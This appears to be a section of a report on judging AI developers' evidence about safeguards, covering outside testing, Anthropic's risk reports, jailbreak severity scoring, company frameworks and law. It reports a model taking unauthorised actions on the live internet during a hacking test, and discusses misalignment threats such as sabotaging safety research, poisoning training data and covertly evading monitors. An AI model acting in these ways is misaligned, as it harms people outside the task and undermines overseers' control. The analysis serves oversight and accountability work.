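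Some of AISI's tests measure capabilities rather than safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test of hacking ability in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. With so few runs, the 95% interval for that rate is roughly 11% to 35%. The cyber safeguards were off, so these results are not evidence about the filters on the released model, Fable 5.

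However, the aftermath is encouraging. AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after noticing the problem, even though the episode reflected badly on its own test environment. In October, AISI and Anthropic, which have different interests, published separate analyses of what the model had done. This is about as close as the field has come to having two organisations check the same result.

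Outside testing can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that all four of the company's other incidents took place in evaluations built by a single outside partner. But the earliest came to light only because Anthropic was gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, before METR had read any of them.

### Which failures become public

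A reviewer's contract largely determines what the public learns about a failure. Suppose outsiders review ten safeguards and reach unfavourable conclusions about three. If the developers block two of the unfavourable reports, readers see one unfavourable review in eight instead of three in ten. The overall impression is then too favourable, even if each published review is honest. The power to block reports can have this effect even when developers don't use it, if reviewers tone down their criticism to avoid being blocked.

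METR's terms with AI companies have improved. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the participating companies had no right to approve it, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. METR still cautions that the project was not designed to provide robust accountability.

People who attack a product's safeguards without an agreement with its developer may breach the terms of use, so they risk losing their accounts and perhaps facing legal action. The more serious their discovery, the more dangerous it may be to admit how they made it. Testers with an agreement get permission, often in exchange for a promise of confidentiality. In both cases some failures stay private, and the published ones probably overrepresent those that developers have already fixed.

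Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing. It would apply only to people who follow established practices, so that it doesn't excuse real attackers or leave victims with nobody to sue. They also recommend accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. Developers could correct factual errors in a report but would have no say over its conclusions. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted version.

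Safe harbours seem the most urgent of these, because they would help the many outsiders who test live products now, while an accreditation system could take years to build. They wouldn't settle when testers should publish their results. A developer needs some time to repair a safeguard, but it could use an open-ended delay to suppress the result. It would help to set a fixed deadline after which testers could publish the result without the method.

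### What an outside check adds to a grade

On the four-step scale, an outside check is useful when it removes a reason for lowering the grade. Different kinds of check remove different reasons.

| Outside check | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the argument | Selective reporting, if the reviewers saw the unpublished results | Nobody outside has tested the safeguard |
| Test of the live product | No independent test, and a setting unlike deployment | Usually no baseline, and often weak attackers |
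| Test with privileged access | No independent test, and the missing baseline if the developer supplies one | Selective reporting, if the developer controls publication |
| Replication | No independent test, and unreliable scoring | Any weakness in the original attackers or test design |

If outside testers with shallow access broke the safeguard, the result should count fully, since customers could do the same. If they failed, their test loses a level because the attackers were weak. Their test also shouldn't restore the level that a stronger test by the developer lost because it wasn't backed by an independent test. An outside test should restore that level only if it would probably have exposed a false claim.

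If the developer paid the testers, the payment terms matter more than the payment itself. A bug bounty pays people for breaking the safeguard, so they have a financial interest in finding failures. A firm on a fixed fee that hopes for another contract has some reason to find fewer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a safeguard has a serious weakness, and that competent testers would find it 60% of the time. If they report everything they find, a clean report lowers the chance of a weakness to about 29%. If they withhold a third of what they find, a clean report lowers it only to about 38%. That clean report is still some evidence that the safeguard works, and any failure those testers do report is as strong as evidence from other testers.

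Paid testers should count as independent if they chose their own methods, could publish without approval and don't rely on the developer for much of their income. If they fail any of these conditions, the deduction for having no independent test should stay. Accenture's future findings on Anthropic's safeguards might not count as independent under the last condition if the contract makes up a large part of Accenture's evaluation business, but neither company has to disclose the figures that would show this.

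Developers and outside testers will often get different results, frequently for ordinary reasons. The outsiders may have tested a later version or been more skilled, in which case both results can be right but support different claims. The difference may also be due to chance. Suppose a developer reports that 2% of attacks succeed, and outsiders succeed in 3 of 50 attempts, or 6%. If the true rate were 2%, they would get 3 or more successes about 8% of the time. If they had succeeded in 30 of 500 attempts, chance would no longer be a believable explanation.

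If two tests disagree even though their versions, attackers and sample sizes match, someone has probably scored the answers wrongly, and the two sides should exchange a sample of answers and rescore it. Until they do, the claim's grade should drop one level for unreliable scoring, whichever side looks more trustworthy.

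## How developers state their confidence

Outsiders see only part of the evidence about any safeguard, so they depend heavily on developers' own statements of confidence. A developer can express confidence in a mitigation, in a model, or in the overall level of risk, and readers easily mistake one for another. A company might rate a risk as low because its filters work well, but it might also do so because the model couldn't do much harm anyway or because few people are likely to try, and neither of those reasons is about the mitigation.

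Anthropic publishes the most detailed statements. Its system cards rate individual models, while its Risk Reports cover the company as a whole. In the first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic says it considers all its models, including those it runs only internally, along with its security and safeguards. For each threat, it discusses how much risk Anthropic adds to the risk other developers' systems already pose, and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

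### The argument in Anthropic's August report

The longest argument in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is about misalignment. Roughly speaking, misalignment is anything going on inside a model that could affect its output and that a well-informed, reasonable person would consider unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The worry is that a misaligned model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with its systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, such as sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of future models. It then makes eight claims:

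1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without being noticed.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown misalignment that is severe and appears across many situations is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations is low.
5. Mitigations are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment and from the kind that appears only in particular situations.
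6. They are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown misalignment that appears across many situations.
7. The list of threats is sufficient.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose is low.

The claims fit together through a formula. For each kind of misalignment,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that mitigations fail to prevent

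Anthropic adds up the results for known misalignment and the two unknown kinds. Mitigations affect only the last factor, so one can infer little from the total about how well they work. If the probability of some kind of misalignment is 0.1%, mitigations that prevent 90% of the harm make the risk ten times smaller than if they prevented none, but many people would call the risk "very low" in both cases.

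Anthropic's argument about mitigations for reversible harm from models used inside the company has four steps: a misaligned model would have to act many times, many of those actions would be monitored, staff would notice at least one, and they would then stop the harm. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole argument has about a 41% chance of holding. For the whole argument to have an 80% chance, each step would need about a 95% chance.

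Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims depend on models lacking strong covert capabilities, because it often reasons that it would have noticed a problem if one existed. If there is a 10% chance that models do have such capabilities, even strong arguments that rely on their absence can't justify much more than 90% confidence.

thezvi accepts several of the claims about models but rejects the one about mitigating unknown, widespread misalignment. If that kind of misalignment exists and nobody knows about it, it has already escaped detection, so measures that depend on detecting it have probably failed too. This objection seems right, although Anthropic claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely" in that case.

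The evidence that mitigations would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misaligned models rates very low on the four-step scale. It can't rate higher than the evidence that monitors catch agents trying to hide their actions, which also rates very low.

Anthropic describes some things that would undermine its conclusions. These include models having stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and models' abilities or tendencies changing suddenly with scale. Its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview had a section on observations that could change the assessment. Firm commitments are harder to find. For example, Anthropic believes that it should be possible to mitigate hidden flaws that a model might plant in code, and that it would invest the necessary resources if required. thezvi asks what would make that investment required, and wants Anthropic to commit to a response in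 advance.

The August report also contains a review by one of the models it assesses. Constantin writes that Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, Claude called the misalignment section candid and largely faithful. But it found part of the section "more reassuring than the full record supports", noted that a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. Claude's praise for an assessment of Claude is worth very little as evidence, but the criticisms are more useful because Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent them.

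### How the ratings changed

The table gives Anthropic's two sets of ratings. The August ratings of automated research and novel weapons come from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (called "sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
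| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible, later corrected to low | Low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |

Anthropic attributed the higher misalignment rating to the recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Constantin said the change reflected uncertainty rather than new evidence. That distinction is hard to maintain, because the incidents showed that models would do things their developer hadn't expected and that the developer could fail to notice. According to Claude's review, senior people at Anthropic had argued for and against the decision.

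thezvi points out a simpler problem. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. If the words mean the same thing throughout, the overall risk could never have been "very low" on these arguments. His own inclination is to call it "medium".

Anthropic gave the same model different risk ratings within weeks. The summary of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave their alignment risk as "low" until 25 June, when Anthropic corrected it to "very low", the rating it had intended. The Opus 5 system card of 24 July repeated that Fable 5 posed very low risk. The August report, published three weeks later, covered Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model and rated the risk as low. A careful company should revise a rating after bad news, but anyone who relied on the July statement had a rating that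 was soon out of date.

After finding that its biology classifiers had not run on contractors' traffic, Anthropic retroactively raised its February risk rating for known types of biological weapons from "very low" to "low", even though the model's abilities had not changed. It had closed the gap by the time it wrote the August report but kept the current rating at "low" too, presumably because it now suspects there are similar gaps it hasn't found.

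### What "low" means

thezvi doubts that there is a strict definition of "very low", "low" and "medium" risk, and calls the conclusion "kind of vibey". Anthropic is more exact about some other terms. In its February report, Anthropic illustrates a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as a proportional increase of 50% or more. It explains the likelihood of sabotage through examples instead. Sabotage on the scale it worries about would be "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably carry out complex tasks and people closely reviewed their work, and "highly plausible" if models did significant technical work with very little oversight.

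Words like these are known to cause confusion. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent recalled an official estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Broad categories can also hide a trend. In October 2025, Anthropic described the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible". In April 2026 it called the risk from Mythos Preview very low but higher than for previous models, and in June it described Claude Sonnet 5 in much the same way relative to earlier Sonnet models. If the risk doubled with each of three successive models, it would end up eight times as high, and the company might still call it "very low" every time.

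Numbers would make such changes visible and let readers add risks together. Readers could also check a developer's record, at least for events that happen fairly often. If a company gave a 10% chance to each of 50 predictions about its safeguards, about five should come true. Nobody can check a 0.1% estimate of a catastrophe this way, and a precise figure could make readers more confident than the people who produced it. On automated research, Anthropic says its staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood, so a single number would misrepresent their views. Publishing the range of staff estimates would solve that problem and give readers more information than the word "low".

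The case for numbers is stronger for mitigations, because developers can measure much of what matters, such as how often a filter fails, how long an expert takes to break it, and how much traffic it covers. Yet Anthropic's clearest numerical thresholds are about capabilities. It treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation as an early warning, and METR considers it plausible that the July models had already reached that point. Anthropic also regards a score of about 85% on an internal test of diagnosing research problems as the level at which a model could replace its research staff. The best model in the August report scored 62.8%.

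Anthropic has set a checkable but non-numerical target for one of its planned safeguards. Before its models reach the threshold for automated research, the company plans to make its internal red team better at finding possible jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. This is a good kind of target because it compares testers with other testers. However, Anthropic could also meet it by running a poorly paid bounty, so it would need to publish how hard the participants tried.

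### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that produce help with cyberattacks. The scale has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Scorers consider four things:

| Factor | When the score is high |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives attackers much more than their existing tools do, enough to help even experts |
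| Breadth | It works for many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Someone who knows the technique needs little further effort or skill to produce a working attack |
| Discoverability | The technique is public, or very easy to find |

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Scorers may raise it, for example if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but they can't lower it. This is sensible because a developer will usually want to play down a jailbreak of its own product. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated 0.

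Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would be rated 0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. The rating therefore depends on what else attackers can use. A developer's record could improve because its competitors released more capable models, without any improvement in its own safeguards.

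People who disagree about capability gain will therefore also disagree about severity. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic objected that other companies' models offered the same capability. Under the draft scale, a jailbreak is merely informational if it gives attackers nothing beyond what they already have. The rule is reasonable, but it would not have settled that dispute, because the government could have accepted the scale and still disputed Anthropic's claim about other models.

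A severity level describes a known jailbreak and doesn't measure how likely it is that a worse one exists. Suppose testers report 40 jailbreaks and none is critical. Even if those 40 were a random sample of all jailbreaks, up to about 7% of the rest could be critical, at 95% confidence. If 200 were still undiscovered, up to about 14 of those could be critical. Real samples aren't random, because testers find the easy jailbreaks first.

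The scale's scoring of discoverability further weakens the claim "no critical jailbreak found". A technique scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted researcher has kept it confidential. Publishing the technique raises its score at once, so a developer could truthfully announce that it knows of no critical jailbreak and have one the next day, even though neither the technique nor the safeguard has changed.

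An accurate statement about what a company has found can mislead readers about what exists. In July, Anthropic correctly reported that it had found three incidents of unauthorised access by its own models, but by September it had established that there were more. A useful statement about jailbreaks would describe the search as well as the most severe jailbreak found, so that readers could judge how likely the search was to find a worse one.

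### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

The other large developers explain their standards for mitigations mainly in safety frameworks, which set out what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. The table compares the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework.

| Developer | What the company judges | Main evidence | Numerical target for mitigations |
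|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whether the safeguards on a deployment are sufficient | Red-teaming, bug bounties, benchmarks, monitoring | None |
| Google DeepMind | Whether a safety case for a deployment is adequate | Tests of mitigations, threat modelling | None |
| xAI | Whether a model answers too many restricted requests | Benchmarks | Fewer than 1 in 20 answered |
| Meta | How much risk a model poses after mitigation | Threat modelling, expert testing | None |

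OpenAI's framework comes closest to a guide to evidence. An appendix lists claims a developer might make about safeguards and gives examples of how to assess each one. For the claim that malicious users can't get dangerous help from a model, the examples include automated and expert red-teaming, bug bounties, jailbreak benchmarks, and the number of jailbreaks found in earlier deployments. For the claim that monitoring will stop misuse in time, OpenAI would look at how well its monitors perform. The list is sensible, but it mixes evidence of very different strength. An expert attack on the deployed system could earn a high grade, whereas a small number of known jailbreaks in past deployments may only mean that the company didn't notice others.

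OpenAI judges safeguards by whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It doesn't define "sufficiently". An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a "Critical" cyber rating, it was therefore reporting its own staff's judgement that the safeguards were good enough.

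The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. A safeguard could therefore become "sufficient" without any new evidence that it works.

When a Google DeepMind model reaches a dangerous level of capability, the company prepares a safety case, and an internal body decides whether the case is adequate. Under its 2025 framework, Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic outcome unless it judged that mitigations had reduced the risk to "moderate". Neither company specified a failure rate or an amount of testing that would determine whether mitigations are adequate.

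xAI did set a number, and its example shows why numbers alone aren't enough. Grok 4.5 answered only about 4% of FAR.AI's harmful requests when they came without a jailbreak, which is under the limit of 1 in 20 (though xAI's own test uses different requests). But most of the attacks that FAR.AI's expert built worked on it. A target for a failure rate needs to specify how hard the attackers try, or a company can meet it with a safeguard that hardly slows anyone down.

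### Scorecards of company frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The median score was 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, and 21% for risk treatment, which includes mitigations. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the twelve companies' best practice on each criterion would have scored 52%.

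These low scores are good evidence that the frameworks are vague, but much weaker evidence about whether safeguards work. Some criteria concern proof that mitigations are sufficient, but the graders looked for that proof in the framework documents and did not attack any safeguards themselves. A company could raise its score by rewriting its framework without changing its filters, and a company with excellent filters could score badly because it had promised little.

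For the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, a panel of experts grades companies on more than their frameworks, including governance, information sharing and risk assessment. No company scored above C+ in the December 2025 edition. Part of the index measures performance, using some benchmark results on how safely models behave, but most of it concerns what companies promise, practise and disclose. Each company's overall grade combines all of this into a single letter.

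A company that has committed to outside testing is more likely to discover that a safeguard fails, and a company that has set no thresholds can always decide that its safeguards are good enough. A scorecard of companies' promises and practices is therefore a reasonable guide to which of them would tell the public about a failure. A buyer who wants to know whose filter is harder to break should look at attack results.

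### Whether candour is punished

Some people argue that companies suffer for publishing frank assessments while vague ones escape criticism, and Anthropic's experience gives this some support. In February 2026 the company published a risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 that rated the risk of sabotage very low but not negligible. It also reported that, in certain tests, the model had knowingly helped in small ways with "heinous crimes", and Axios quoted the phrase in the headline *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Reporters could not have quoted it if the company had skipped those tests or kept the results private.

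Detailed arguments also give critics more to attack. After reading the August report, thezvi became slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments. He can't judge the arguments of a company that publishes only its conclusion. Constantin notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

But companies also get credit for being frank. thezvi was grateful for the August report because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected Anthropic to disclose them all. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticises the card because outsiders can't reproduce several of its best benchmark results. It adds that reporting such results is common, and that Anthropic provides more information than OpenAI and Google on how it compares models and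 on whether test material had leaked into training data.

Political pressure is harder to classify as punishment. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about the three incidents it had disclosed, Rep. Casar's office objected to gaps in the disclosure, but a company that had disclosed nothing would not have received the letter.

Nobody has measured how many customers or how much investment developers lose by being candid, or how much regulation they attract. Anthropic published a franker report in August despite the February headlines. The headlines may have discouraged other companies, but a decision not to publish leaves no public trace. The argument is plausible enough to justify caution about rewarding companies for reassuring words. Under the four-step scale, a developer that publishes no test is graded "very low", so it can't get a better grade by staying silent than by publishing a failure.

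Disclosure rules can reduce the disadvantage by applying to everyone, but they can reveal a risk without showing how serious it is. US companies that want to sell shares to the public must list the risks to investors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its October filing to these risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The filing lists the possibility of AI causing a disaster alongside the possibility of losing key staff. This warning is more worrying than a rating of "low" but compatible with it, because the filing lists what could happen without estimating how likely it is.

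### What the law requires developers to show

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most demanding rules about mitigations. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must use safety mitigations that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including uncertainty about how well the mitigations work.

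Before releasing such a model, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report that says why it considers the risks acceptable, describes the mitigations and their limitations, and gives the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This last requirement is valuable because the company must state in advance what would change its mind. The code doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a minimum amount of testing, so companies can satisfy it with evidence of quite different strength. The public may see only a summary, with sensitive details removed. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

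California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they apply mitigations, how they review before deployment whether those mitigations are adequate, and how they use third parties to assess them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to prove that a mitigation works or to use an outside evaluator.

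Anthropic keeps its voluntary reports separate from these duties. In a footnote to its February report, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses SB 53's definition in other documents. A "low" rating in a Risk Report therefore does not refer to the law's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made in good faith and with reasonable grounds. This should discourage outright lies, but it could encourage vague wording. A regulator can check a claim that a filter stops 98% of attacks in a specified test, but would find it much harder to show that a developer was wrong to call a risk "low". Requiring developers to publish the test behind each claim, with the number of attempts and failures, would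 make vague wording less useful as protection.
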